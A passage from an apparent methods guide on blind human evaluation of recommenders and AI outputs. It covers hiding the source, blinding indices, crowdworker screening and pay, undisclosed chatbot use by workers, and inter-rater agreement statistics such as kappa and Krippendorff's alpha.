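1. One colleague, who takes no further part, gives each system a meaningless code such as K or R and keeps the key.
2. A script puts every output into the same template, with one style for titles, one font and one image size. It also removes openings such as "Here are five films you might enjoy".
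3. For each worker and each case, the script draws at random which output appears as "A" and which as "B". The letters belong to places on the screen, so a worker cannot learn that "A" is always the clever one. The same draw deals with position bias.
4. Somebody checks everything a worker could see, including the task's title, the requester's name, the instructions, the image file names and the web addresses. A poster called "moon_newmodel.jpg" gives the source away to anyone who hovers over it, and "Help us improve our AI" tells workers what the requester hopes to find.
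5. The team writes down its rules for excluding workers and counting ties, applies them while the systems are still K and R, and saves the result.
6. The analyst runs the complete analysis on K and R, and only then does the colleague open the key.

Published studies have taken some of these steps. Haverals and Martin randomised the side on which each passage appeared and the order of the pairs, and they did not mention AI in the blind group's instructions. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), the researchers removed formatting markers, turn counts and response-length data from interview transcripts before psychiatrists judged them. No psychiatrist scored both transcripts of a matched pair, and the study excluded anyone who had recently published on AI in psychiatry, in case they had prior expectations.

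*Cross-Person Identity Change Under Source-Coupled Multi-Human Generation* (2026), which tested pictures from an image generator, is a useful model for handling exclusions. The researchers had to change their panel of raters during the study, but they did so without access to the results and fixed the final panel before decoding the conditions. Readers can therefore trust that the change was not made to favor a preferred result. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) went further by blinding its analysts to both the language model that had written each answer and the team member who had scored it.

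An analyst can still guess which system a code stands for if, for example, K wins 70% of comparisons and everyone expects the new model to win. It helps to write the analysis on a copy of the data in which a script has shuffled the codes, so that any pattern is due to chance, and to run it on the real codes only after every decision is final.

### How the source shows anyway

Ana's baseline recommends the same five popular films to everyone. A worker who judges ten viewers will see *Titanic* and *Forrest Gump* ten times and will soon recognise the baseline. Labelling the lists with neutral letters and randomising their sides cannot hide it, because the films identify it. The only real protection is to give each worker few cases, which means recruiting more workers.

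Small differences in format also reveal the source. The public MovieLens data list one of those films as "Lion King, The (1994)", while a language model would write "The Lion King". A ground truth of one film is easy to spot next to lists of five. In a study of chat replies, typing mistakes suggest that a person wrote the reply, because language models seldom make them. The recommendations themselves can contain clues, such as a shop's own brand appearing repeatedly in its suggestions. The workers who judged related books in Chen's study looked them up on the booksellers' sites, so they knew whose suggestions they were rating.

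*Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions* (Shen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) shows how a careful design can still reveal the source. The paper evaluates two methods of suggesting questions that users of an assistant in an Adobe product might ask next. Ten annotators compared the old method's suggestions with the new one's, in random order and without being told which was which. They judged the new suggestions more useful in 35.4% of comparisons and the old ones in 27.8%. But the prompt for the new method told the language model to end each question with its category in brackets, such as "(Expansion)", and the old method had no categories. The paper does not say whether the researchers removed these tags before showing the questions to the annotators. If they did not, an annotator could have learned to tell the methods apart after a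 few comparisons. The annotators' instructions also address them as "Dear colleague", so some of them may have known which method their company hoped to adopt.

It is hard to remove every clue to the source without damaging what the study is supposed to test. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared pairs of answers to doctors' questions. Tools cite different kinds of source in different styles, so the citations could reveal which company's tool produced an answer. The researchers therefore randomly assigned each expert to see answers with or without citations, and used the version without them for their main analysis. But two of the five questions asked which answer had the more authoritative sources and which was easier to verify, and both seem very hard to answer without citations. A study of film recommenders would have the same problem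 if it removed explanations such as "because you watched *Alien*" and then asked workers which system gave better explanations.

Rewriting everything in one style doesn't completely hide the source either. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested whether language models could identify the author of a single text. The models picked up on details such as a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks, spaced dashes and missing serial commas. Having an AI paraphrase a human's text only partly hid the author, because clues in the content survived. Paid workers are unlikely to study quotation marks, but the result shows that texts contain many clues to their source.

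Workers also guess a text's source from features that don't reveal it. When Nahar and colleagues asked participants how they thought the comments had been written, many pointed to typos, a conversational tone, emotional language, bad grammar or a "generic" feel. Everyone had read comments from the same collection, written by people with help from AI, so participants could not have used these features to tell whether the label was true. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), readers struggled to tell human haiku from AI ones, and their ratings were more closely related to who they thought had written a poem than to who actually had.

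Mistaken clues of this kind do not bias a comparison as long as they are equally common in every condition. If workers take typos as a sign of a human and both systems make typos at the same rate, the belief adds noise without favouring either system. If only the ground truth contains typos, the belief consistently favours or penalises it. Spelling and punctuation are therefore among the details that must match across conditions before launch.

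### Asking workers to guess

A researcher can test the blinding by asking workers to name the source. This question has to come after the last judgement because it reveals that one of the outputs came from a program. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) has a usable wording. Judges saw two texts, in random positions, that argued for the same side in a debate about remote work. They had to wait ten seconds before answering "Which one was written by a human?" and could also say how confident they were. A test of blinding also needs a "don't know" button, because otherwise workers who have no idea must guess.

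Medical researchers have a measure for such answers, Bang's blinding index, which they use to check whether patients in a drug trial worked out which treatment they were getting:

Bang's index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all answers, including "don't know"

If 45 of 100 workers guess the source correctly, 25 guess wrong and 30 don't know, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ 100 = 0.20. It would be 1 if everybody guessed right, −1 if everybody guessed wrong, and about 0 if the guesses were random. One way to read 0.20 is that 20 workers knew the source and another 50 guessed, half of them correctly. Leaving out the unsure workers would give 20 ÷ 70 = 0.29 and overstate how far blinding failed.

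With only 100 answers the index is imprecise. Its standard error is

√[(share who guessed − index²) ÷ number of answers] = √[(0.70 − 0.04) ÷ 100] ≈ 0.08

so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.04 and 0.36. A study with 20 workers can say almost nothing about whether its blinding held.

When workers see one output at a time, the researcher should compute the index separately for each condition. Suppose 100 workers see the model's film, and 60 say that a program chose it, 20 say a human did and 20 don't know. The index is 0.40, which would suggest a serious leak if taken alone. If another 100 workers see Ana's real choice and answer in the same proportions, the index there is −0.40. These workers cannot tell the sources apart, and most of them guess that a program chose the film in both conditions.

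The effect of a leak depends on how workers react to knowing the source. Suppose the model would win 60% of fully blind comparisons and the index is 0.20, so a fifth of workers know the source. In the worst case, they all vote against the model because of it, and its win rate falls to 0.8 × 60% = 48%, which reverses the result. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, however, correct labels lowered the AI's share by only 7.5 points when everybody saw them. If a fifth of workers know the source and react about as strongly, the loss is 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5 points, which would change the result only if it were close.

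### When liking drives the guess

Workers guess the source of an output from how much they like it, as well as from clues in it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures came from a human or an AI, and then named their favourite. People said their own favourite was human-made 76.6% of the time, while others said so of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. After allowing for how readily each person said "human" and how human each picture looked to everybody, the difference was 22.1 percentage points. It was almost the same for favourites made by AI (21.8) and by people (22.4), so it doesn't come from art lovers recognising real paintings.

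People named their favourite last in that test, so they may have picked from the pictures they already believed to be human. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing its author. For every extra point on a seven-point scale, a poem was 11.5 percentage points more likely to be judged human-written, even though the AI poems had higher ratings overall. An earlier study of images, which they cite, randomised the order of the two questions and found the link either way, so changing the order won't remove it. The data cannot show whether people enjoy a work more because they think a human made it, or think a human made it because they enjoy it.

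A recommendation study can therefore produce an index of 0.20 without any leak. Suppose nothing on the screen hints at the source, 70 of 100 workers offer a guess, and each guesses that a human chose the film they prefer. If 45 prefer Ana's real choice and 25 prefer the model's, 45 guesses will be right and 25 wrong. If the model's film is more popular by the same margin, the index will be −0.20, and the researcher may conclude that the blinding was excellent, although the guesses only reflect the workers' preferences.

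Cross-tabulating guesses and preferences helps show whether workers guess the source only from what they like. Suppose 60 of 100 workers prefer the real choice, and 45 of them (75%) guess the source correctly. Of the 40 who prefer the model's film, 10 (25%) guess correctly. In both groups, three in four workers credited their favourite to a human, and the two percentages add up to 100%, as they would if only liking guided the guesses. If 18 of the 40 had guessed correctly (45%), the sum would be 120%, and something besides liking must have helped them. The check assumes that liking affects guesses equally whichever source the favourite comes from, as it did in the picture test. It also fails if workers recognise the source first and always prefer what they take to be human, because the sum is then 100% however much information about the source has leaked.

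If a researcher suspects that the style of the film titles reveals which recommendations came from the model, an experiment can test this. A random half of the workers see the titles as they are, and the other half see them all in one style. The difference in win rate between the halves measures the effect of the style directly, without relying on anyone's guesses.

### When users know that a machine chose

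Blinding removes information that users normally have. People who open a film service don't think a friend picked the films on the screen. If they trust a program's suggestions less, or follow them less readily, that affects how well the recommender will perform, and a blind test doesn't measure it. A program that predicts better than a spouse, as in the jokes study, is of little use to somebody who refuses to rely on it. Labels are also becoming harder to avoid. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, note that several jurisdictions now require disclosure of AI-generated content. These rules apply more directly to a chatbot that writes its recommendations than to a program that ranks existing films.

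The picture test shows how much the results of blind and labelled tests can differ for the same people. Among those who liked AI art least, 47% chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, and 80% of those who did believed a human had made it. A blind study would count them as satisfied with the AI's work, but many of them would probably have chosen another picture if the AI-made ones had been labelled.

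A blind test is the right way to find out which system picks better films, and a labelled test is the right way to find out how people will receive the picks. But a labelled test has to imitate the label users will see, and a screen that sets "chosen by a human" against "chosen by AI" rarely does. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment with Airbnb host profiles in which an AI label lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. They also report that when some items carry a warning, people find the unlabelled items more credible. Customers of a film service see no such mixture, since a program chooses everything, so a labelled study will come closer to their experience if each worker sees outputs under a single label rather than two labels side by side.

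When a study compares a baseline with a new model, the researcher can avoid the conflict. Because both are programs, the instructions can truthfully say that a program chose every list, while the codes still hide which program it was. The conflict arises only when Ana's real choice is among the options, because telling workers that a program chose *Jurassic Park* would be a deception. Nahar and colleagues obtained ethical approval for false labels and told participants the truth afterwards, but a researcher who only wants to compare films can leave the source unmentioned.

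Running both blind and labelled tests is worthwhile when a company is about to launch a visible AI feature, or when a paper claims that people prefer a model's recommendations to human ones. Each worker should see only one version, because somebody who has seen the labels cannot forget them. If workers prefer the model's recommendations only when the source is hidden, the recommendations are good but workers distrust the source, which a better explanation might fix. If they prefer them only when the source is labelled, they are responding to the brand rather than to the films recommended.

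Measuring a label's effect by comparing win rates from blind and labelled tests takes about four times as many judgements in total as testing one win rate against an even split, for a difference of the same size. A team that can afford only one test should usually run it blind if it is still choosing between models, since it can test the label's wording later on the model it keeps.

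## Recruiting workers and removing bad data

Some workers will read Ana's history carefully, and others will click through as fast as they can. Researchers can keep careless workers out beforehand or drop their answers afterwards, but both methods also exclude some careful workers.

### A full specification

In September 2026, the month Mechanical Turk closed, *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026) described in unusual detail a study run on the platform. The study tested whether AI models can judge answers to questions about very long videos, and had people confirm which of two answers was better. It didn't cover recommendations, but choosing between two answers is much like choosing between two recommended films, such as *Moon* and *Titanic*.

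| Step | What Islam and Song did |
|---|---|
| Approval rate | At least 95% over the worker's lifetime |
| Past work | At least 1,000 approved HITs |
| Country | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK or the US |
| Amazon's label | Masters |
| Judgements | Three workers for each of 152 pairs |
| Answer | A forced choice, with a written reason of at least 20 words |
| Checks | Trivial questions, about one item in ten; one failure discards all of a worker's ratings |
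| Time | 87 hours in total; median of 7 to 11 minutes, depending on the worker |
| Pay | $8.23 an hour on average |

The workers picked the intended answer 93% of the time and passed all 40 checks. Either the entry requirements had already kept careless workers out, or the checks were too easy to catch them. Islam and Song don't report how many people produced the 456 ratings, so a reader can't tell whether the result rests on a few workers or many.

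### Who may take part

Approval rate is the most common requirement for workers and one of the weakest. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) tested it in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* by having workers rate 200 short stories written by people. They repeated the task with new workers, first with no requirements, then adding an approval rate above 90%, then at least 1,000 approved HITs, then residence in an English-speaking country.

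Average coherence scores out of five were 3.92, 4.07, 3.85 and 4.11. English teachers gave the same stories 4.38. The approval rate and HIT count requirements made no consistent difference. The country requirement seemed to help, but when Karpinska and colleagues repeated the strictest version on two other days, the averages were 3.92 and 4.05, so much of the gain could be due to which workers took part. A separate run gives better evidence that country matters, because workers with the same record from countries where English is not the main language gave the stories 3.45.

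Approval rates don't help tell workers apart because requesters seldom reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers had an approval rate of 98% or more. Rejections may also be unfair. Kauffman, who worked on the platform and organised other workers there, describes mass rejections of completed work, suspensions by faulty algorithms, and bans for sharing an IP address with a family member. A strict threshold can therefore exclude a careful worker whose work was unfairly rejected by one requester.

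Requiring a minimum number of past HITs removes beginners, whom an approval-rate requirement does not exclude, but a researcher may want beginners. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, note that the busiest workers usually have high approval rates, so a lower approval threshold gives access to people who have seen fewer studies. Requiring Masters status selects even more strongly for long experience, and none of the experiments in this section tested whether it improves judgements.

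Limiting a study to certain countries helps find workers who are fluent in the study's language, but it removes fluent speakers who live elsewhere, and some workers evade it by disguising their location. If a film service's customers are British, the country filter also helps find workers who know similar films, because a worker in Manila may speak perfect English but know different films from a worker in Manchester.

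### A practice round

The English teachers told Karpinska and colleagues that they needed 10 to 20 stories before their ratings settled, but most Mechanical Turk workers in that study rated only one or two. A practice round gives workers' ratings time to settle and can also serve as an entrance test.

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) built a screening test for people who judge automatic summaries. They admitted 200 US workers with an approval rate of at least 99% and more than 1,000 approved HITs. The workers studied examples, explained the task in their own words and then judged three summaries on six qualities. Despite these records, 62 of the 200 failed a simple attention check. Only 26 matched the researchers' judgements closely enough to continue, and 12 of those finished a second task of about an hour.

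Eight of the 12 workers who passed the test went on to the real task, where their agreement was 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1. Among 276 workers who had not taken the test, it was 0.08. The test cost $514, or about $43 for each worker who passed.

But the workers who passed did not clearly agree with experts. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between their scores and the experts' was 0.03, with a margin of error from −0.61 to 0.65. That range is too wide to show whether these workers were good judges or only people who make the same mistakes.

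An entrance test is even riskier for recommendations. If the researcher thinks that *Moon* suits Ana and admits only workers who agree, the results will be biased toward the researcher's opinion. A practice round for Ana's task can safely test whether workers understand whose taste counts, for instance by asking why a viewer who hates horror might still get *Alien* on a list. It shouldn't test which film is better, and it should use films that none of the systems under study recommended.

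Zhang and colleagues paid $1 for the first test, or $2 an hour by their estimate, so the 174 unsuccessful workers spent about half an hour at that rate and never reached the better-paid part.

### Pay

Islam and Song's workers earned about $1.57 per judgement, while workers in Habibi and Popescu-Belis's 2012 study of meeting documents earned two cents. Islam and Song's workers earned nearly eighty times as much per judgement but only about five times as much per hour ($8.23 against about $1.60), because their video task took minutes and the document task took seconds.

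The price of a HIT is therefore hard to judge without knowing how long it takes. *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation* (2021) also describes a two-cent task, in which workers clicked "yes" if they had heard of a conspiracy theory about a given topic. The researchers estimated that this paid roughly $9 an hour, at a time when workers typically earned $2 to $5. At $9 an hour, two cents pays for eight seconds of work.

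Researchers disagree about how much raising pay improves the answers. *Are We The Baddies?* argues that researchers may be getting the data they deserve, and that decent pay signals to participants that their answers matter. Cuskley and Sulik pay at least $12 an hour and estimate how long a task takes from a pilot on the same platform. They warn that low pay puts off US workers and frustrates those who accept it.

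Still, good pay did not prevent bad data in some recent Mechanical Turk samples. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, offered the same $1.15, or about $8 an hour, on three platforms and got far worse answers on Mechanical Turk. There is good reason to expect higher pay to keep careful workers, but it also attracts careless ones, so researchers still need to check the answers.

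### Gold questions and attention checks

An attention check tells the worker what to answer, such as "choose 'strongly disagree' for this item". It is easy to write, but an experienced worker can spot it while skimming everything else. A gold question looks like a normal item but has a known answer, so it is harder to spot. It is also harder to write, because most questions about taste have no right answer. A viewer's real choice can serve as the known answer only when it is obvious, like the third film of a trilogy. Questions about information on the screen, such as "Which of these films has this viewer already seen?", are safer because they have one right answer that doesn't depend on the worker's taste.

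The number of gold questions to include depends on how often workers pass them by chance and how often careful workers make honest mistakes. With two options, a worker who never reads the questions will pass half of them on average, while a careful worker might get 95% right.

| Rule for staying in | Random clickers who stay | Careful workers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 right out of 3 | 13% | 14% |
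| 5 right out of 5 | 3% | 23% |
| At least 4 out of 5 | 19% | 2% |
| At least 8 out of 10 | 5% | 1% |

A rule that allows no mistakes removes many honest people, and it removes more of them as questions are added. Allowing a couple of misses out of ten keeps more honest workers and catches more careless ones, but it requires ten extra judgements per worker. Cuskley and Sulik likewise count participants as unusable only if they fail more than one check. Islam and Song's rule of one failure was stricter, but careful people presumably almost never get their trivial questions wrong.

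### Time limits and a cap per worker

Fast answers are suspicious, but Amazon's recorded times were unreliable. Workers could accept several HITs at once in different tabs and do them one after another, so the recorded times included waiting. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between one submission and the next. By this measure, one worker whose recorded average was 360 seconds had spent an average of 22, and typically 13. The fastest teacher took about four times as long to read and rate a story.

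They then removed every worker whose typical time was under 40 seconds. This discarded 42% of the ratings on average, ranging from 20% to 72% across runs. Filtering by time did not always help, though. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the untested workers who had spent long enough to read the text and had finished at least three HITs, agreement hardly changed.

A minimum time also excludes people who work quickly. A film enthusiast may need only five seconds to choose between *Moon* and *Titanic* for Ana, so a 40-second threshold would remove some of the best judges. The researcher should set the minimum from a pilot with attentive workers on the same platform. A maximum time does little to identify careless workers, and a tight one mainly excludes slow readers. As Cuskley and Sulik note, a two-hour submission may come from somebody who watched television throughout or from somebody who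 opened the page, had lunch and then worked carefully.

Capping the number of tasks per worker stops a few people from deciding the result. In Karpinska and colleagues' experiments, most workers rated one or two stories while a handful rated over half of them, and the fastest workers were often among the busiest. If a study needs 500 judgements and nobody may give more than 20, at least 25 people take part and no one contributes more than 4%. The researcher loses some practised judges under a cap. With fewer than about 20 judgements per worker, it is also hard to tell whether someone always clicks the same side.

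### Fixing the rules in advance

Excluding workers can change scores by as much as the difference between the systems being compared. On one day of Karpinska and colleagues' experiment, removing the fast workers raised the average coherence score of the human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33. In another run, where workers saw a human story beside one by GPT-2, an early language model, the human stories scored 0.44 higher on coherence. So a researcher who filtered only one condition, or chose the exclusion threshold after seeing the scores, could create or erase a gap of about that size.

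For Ana's study, a team might write down the following before collecting anything:

1. Drop a worker who misses more than two of ten gold questions.
2. Drop a worker whose typical time is below the fastest attentive person's in the pilot.
3. Drop a worker who clicks the same side in at least 19 of 20 pairs.
4. Recruit replacements until each pair has five judgements from workers who pass.
5. Report the result with and without the dropped workers.
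6. Pay everybody.

The last rule is to decide separately whether to exclude an answer and whether to reject the worker's submission. Zhang and colleagues rejected no work, even from people who failed their tests. Never rejecting work leaves approval rates uninformative, but rejecting it because of a faulty check damages the worker's record across the whole platform.

### How bad the data became

Kay designed a simple test in which participants rated how well 54 statements described them. The statements formed 27 pairs of opposites, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one should disagree with the other, so answers to each pair should correlate negatively. Kay ran the survey in 2024 on Prolific, on Connect (CloudResearch's platform) and twice on Mechanical Turk. The first Mechanical Turk run had no requirements for workers, and the second was limited to workers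 who had done more than 500 tasks and had approval rates above 95%.

| Sample | People | Pairs clearly negative, as expected | Pairs clearly positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect | 100 | 21 of 27 | 0 |
| Prolific | 100 | 23 of 27 | 0 |
| Mechanical Turk, open | 400 | 0 | 26 |
| The same after screening | 211 | 0 | 18 |
| Mechanical Turk, with requirements | 600 | 0 | 26 |
| The same after screening | 232 | 1 | 7 |

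On Mechanical Turk, people who said they talked a lot also tended to say they rarely talked. Kay attributes this to careless people picking the same option, or alternating between two neighbouring ones, all the way down the page, rather than answering at random, which would have given correlations near zero. The screening removed anyone who answered too fast, gave the same answer to over half the items in a row or failed two of four attention checks. It removed 47% of the open sample and 61% of the sample with supposedly better records.

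Careless answers matter most in recommender studies that ask several rating questions about each list. If many workers tick "agree" for everything, their ratings of relevance, novelty and satisfaction will rise and fall together, and the researcher may conclude that novel lists satisfy people. Randomised side-by-side choices are less affected, because careless clicks can make a real preference look smaller but don't create a false one.

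Kay's samples come from a few days in 2024, and he says data from many years ago may have been better. So his result shouldn't be used to judge a study from 2012.

### Whether screening restores quality

A more extreme figure had circulated since 2022, when a report on a mental-health questionnaire concluded that only 14 of 529 Mechanical Turk responses (2.6%) were usable. Cuskley and Sulik dispute the method behind it. Of the 529 people, 193 were ineligible, 136 failed a quiz on the consent form and 44 gave up, so 373 never took part in the study. Of the remaining 156, 16 (about 10%) failed an attention check, compared with 14% to 18% of participants in laboratories, even when researchers motivate or watch them. The survey also took up to 50 minutes and paid around $6, while Cuskley and Sulik recommend 5 to 15 minutes. Most of the final exclusions were for odd or repetitive answers to an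 exercise that asked people to describe themselves in at least 20 sentences, and bored people might give such answers as easily as bots. *Too Anecdotal to Be True?*, another reply, also blames the study's design.

Removing people who never took part changes the figure to 14 of 156, or 9%, which is still very low. Cuskley and Sulik put more weight on other studies, in which around 60% of unfiltered workers gave acceptable data. They add that CloudResearch's service for vetting Mechanical Turk workers raised data quality to Prolific's level and sometimes above it. In an article from the Association for Psychological Science, Sulik compares using unfiltered data to drinking from a river fed by a sewer.

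These findings are consistent with Kay's if the timing of screening matters. Kay used three simple checks to remove bad answers after a single survey, and many careless workers still got through. CloudResearch vetted workers beforehand, as Zhang and colleagues did with their entrance test, and both groups agreed about equally well on the same task (0.51 and 0.53). Islam and Song's good results in 2026 also came after heavy restrictions on entry, though their task had right answers and the interface highlighted the differences between the two options. So a late Mechanical Turk study that recruited from a vetted list deserves more trust than one that relied on a 95% approval rate and removed bad data afterwards.

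### Workers who answer with AI

Checks for inattention catch careless workers by their wrong answers, so a worker who pastes the questions into a chatbot may pass them all. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early attempt to measure chatbot use by workers in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise a medical abstract, recorded their keystrokes and trained a program to recognise ChatGPT's summaries. The program classified 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries as AI-written, depending on the confidence threshold. At the stricter threshold, it classified as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting.

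Veselovsky and colleagues chose the task partly because it was easy to hand to a chatbot. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) later found the same problem in ordinary surveys. Of the seven survey studies it examined, those conducted after 2022 had a significantly larger share of AI-generated answers.

In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a short survey about drones and privacy with 150 people on Prolific and 100 on Mechanical Turk (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They required an approval rate above 98% and paid the equivalent of $15 an hour. They recorded typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs, and counted a participant as using AI if at least one written answer seemed to come from it. The share ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm any individual case, so these are shares of participants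 with suspicious answers, but differences in pasting habits are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Preventing workers from using AI proved difficult. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, the quality of the answers fell. On Prolific, they found no AI use among the 50 people they had asked to avoid it, but so few of the people they hadn't asked used it that the difference could be due to chance.

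The largest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers by time with the 712,930 tasks they had submitted since December 2022. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one task, only 1% of submissions involved it, and the 21 heaviest users accounted for 64% of those. The 1% figure excludes any use of other AI services, but it is probably above the Prolific average because the study included only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly.

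### Why a click leaves less trace

Researchers can detect a chatbot's help in a written answer from its style, its length or signs such as 80 words pasted at once. But if a worker asks a chatbot whether *Moon* or *Titanic* suits Ana and then clicks "A", the researcher receives only a single letter, which an honest worker might also have chosen. Sehgal and colleagues found that 53% of assisted submissions included help with choices, ratings or other fixed answers, which Prolific's AI detector does not screen. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly banned AI.

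Some traces remain, such as a switch to another tab before each answer or unusually regular clicking. Asking for a written reason, as Islam and Song did, gives the researcher some text to inspect. It also gives the worker an incentive to open a chatbot, and nobody has measured which effect is larger in a preference task.

Random clicks split evenly between the two systems, but chatbot answers can consistently favour one. Suppose that honest workers split evenly between the two films and that 10% of workers copy the answer of a chatbot that always picks *Moon*. *Moon* then wins 55% of the votes, and randomising which side each film appears on doesn't help. If only 1% of workers do this, *Moon* wins 50.5%, a bias that few studies could detect. The risk is greatest when a language model is one of the systems under study, since workers might consult the same model that made the recommendations.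 Islam and Song, who used AI models to check one another's work, never let a model check output from its own family because it might favour that output.

A small group of workers produces most of the assisted submissions, so removing those workers works better than inspecting individual answers. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, leaving out the 21 heaviest users cuts the share of assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%. A single study collects too little data on each worker to identify the heavy users, but a platform that follows the same accounts over years could.

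Fully automated respondents are a separate threat. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish a person who gets help with an answer, a person who hands a survey link to an AI agent, and an agent that runs its own platform account with no person involved. They argue that the last is much harder than alarming demonstrations suggest, because Prolific and CloudResearch keep long-term records of each account's identity, devices and behaviour. One co-author works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that agents make up at most 1% of respondents on most platforms.

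Xu and Malkin tried several browser agents on their own survey and found that many identified themselves as AI and declined to answer. A video attention check can catch some of the agents that don't. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes a benchmark by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed such a check, compared with 17% of 240 runs by AI agents. That result dates from March 2026, and the check will become less useful as agents get better at watching video.

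### What a successor platform changes

Sehgal and colleagues counted about 102,000 active Prolific workers in the US, 54,000 in the UK and 13,000 in Canada. When they opened a survey to all three countries without quotas, UK workers took 1,779 of the 2,500 places. A researcher who moves an American film study to Prolific and sets only a language requirement could end up with a mostly British panel. Country quotas would prevent this.

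Mechanical Turk's minimum pay was one cent per assignment. In 2025, according to Kay, Connect required at least $6.50 an hour and Prolific $8. The five experiments that cost Habibi and Popescu-Belis $33 in 2012 would cost roughly $165 at Prolific's minimum. Bad answers also add to the cost. Kay cites a comparison in which each good respondent cost $4.36 on Mechanical Turk and $1.90 on Prolific at the same base pay.

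**Screening.** Masters status has no exact equivalent on other platforms, and the approval rate may be no more informative than on Mechanical Turk, since researchers approved 99.7% of the unassisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data. The better platforms regularly check their members for careless answers, which spares researchers some of the checking they had to do on Mechanical Turk. Researchers still need gold questions, a cap per worker and written exclusion rules just as much, because the platform has no standard for judging whether an answer to a question about Ana is careful.

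Better workers can make the same two systems look further apart. In Kay's open Mechanical Turk sample, 48% of participants tended to give similar answers to opposite statements, compared with 1% on Connect and nobody on Prolific. Suppose 70% of attentive workers prefer *Moon*. If 45% of the crowd clicks at random, *Moon* wins 61% of comparisons, and if 2% does, it wins almost 70%. If a team measured 61% for last year's model on Mechanical Turk and 70% for this year's on Prolific, the model may not have improved. To find out, the team has to rerun last year's comparison with the new workers, using the same films and the same screen.

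## Measuring agreement and testing the difference

After excluding careless workers, the researcher has a set of choices, such as five workers' verdicts on *Moon* and *Titanic* for each of many viewers like Ana. The researcher still has to check whether other workers would have given the same verdicts, and whether the model's lead is larger than chance would produce.

### Agreement beyond chance

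Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two workers give the same answer. If Ben and Carla judge recommendations for 100 viewers and pick the same film for 70 of them, their raw agreement is 70%. But two workers who never read the screen would also agree often. Suppose each picks the model's film 60% of the time, regardless of the viewer. Both pick the model's film in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases and the baseline's film in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so they agree 52% of the time by chance.

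Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For Ben and Carla, kappa is (0.70 − 0.52) ÷ 0.48 = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Chance agreement rises as one answer becomes more common. If both workers had picked the model 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 68%, and the same 70% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.06.

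Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe how the American retailer Target uses a language model to find bad recommendations on its site. To test the method, two expert reviewers marked the poor recommendations among 498 pairs of products and recommended items. They agreed on 85.3% of the pairs. But only about 17.5% of the recommendations were poor, so two people flagging pairs at random at that rate would agree 71.1% of the time. The reviewers' kappa was therefore 0.49. OpenAI's model o3 agreed with one of the reviewers on 84.5% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.52. This kappa is higher despite the lower raw agreement because o3 flagged more pairs (about 23%, inferred from its agreement and kappa), which reduces chance agreement.

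Nesen and colleagues also give an adjusted kappa for the two reviewers, which assumes that chance agreement is always 50%. It is 0.71, which looks much better than the unadjusted kappa. If each reviewer flagged 17.5% of the pairs, then when one called a recommendation poor, the other did so only about 58% of the time. For a team that wants to know whether people can recognise a bad recommendation, the 58% is more useful than the 0.71, which mostly reflects the many acceptable pairs.

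### Many workers and star ratings

Kappa compares two people who judged the same cases. In a crowdworker study, several people judge each case, and rarely the same ones. Krippendorff's alpha copes with any number of workers and with missing answers:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is the disagreement between answers to the same case, and expected disagreement is the disagreement between answers drawn from the whole study. The researcher also decides how much a near miss counts as disagreement. Suppose Ben gives four films 1, 2, 4 and 5 stars, and Carla gives them 2, 2, 5 and 4. They match on only one film but are never more than one star apart. If every mismatch counts the same, alpha is 0.09. If disagreement is the squared difference in stars, alpha is 0.84. The ordinal version, which is common for star ratings, also gives credit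 for near misses but uses only the order of the ratings.

A paper should report which version of an agreement statistic it used. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three raters scored the correctness of a chatbot's answers to students on a scale from 0 to 2. All three gave the same score to only 55.8% of the answers, yet ordinal alpha was 0.69. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters and gives no credit for near misses, was lower.

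The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how much of the spread in the ratings comes from the things rated:

ICC = variance between films ÷ total variance

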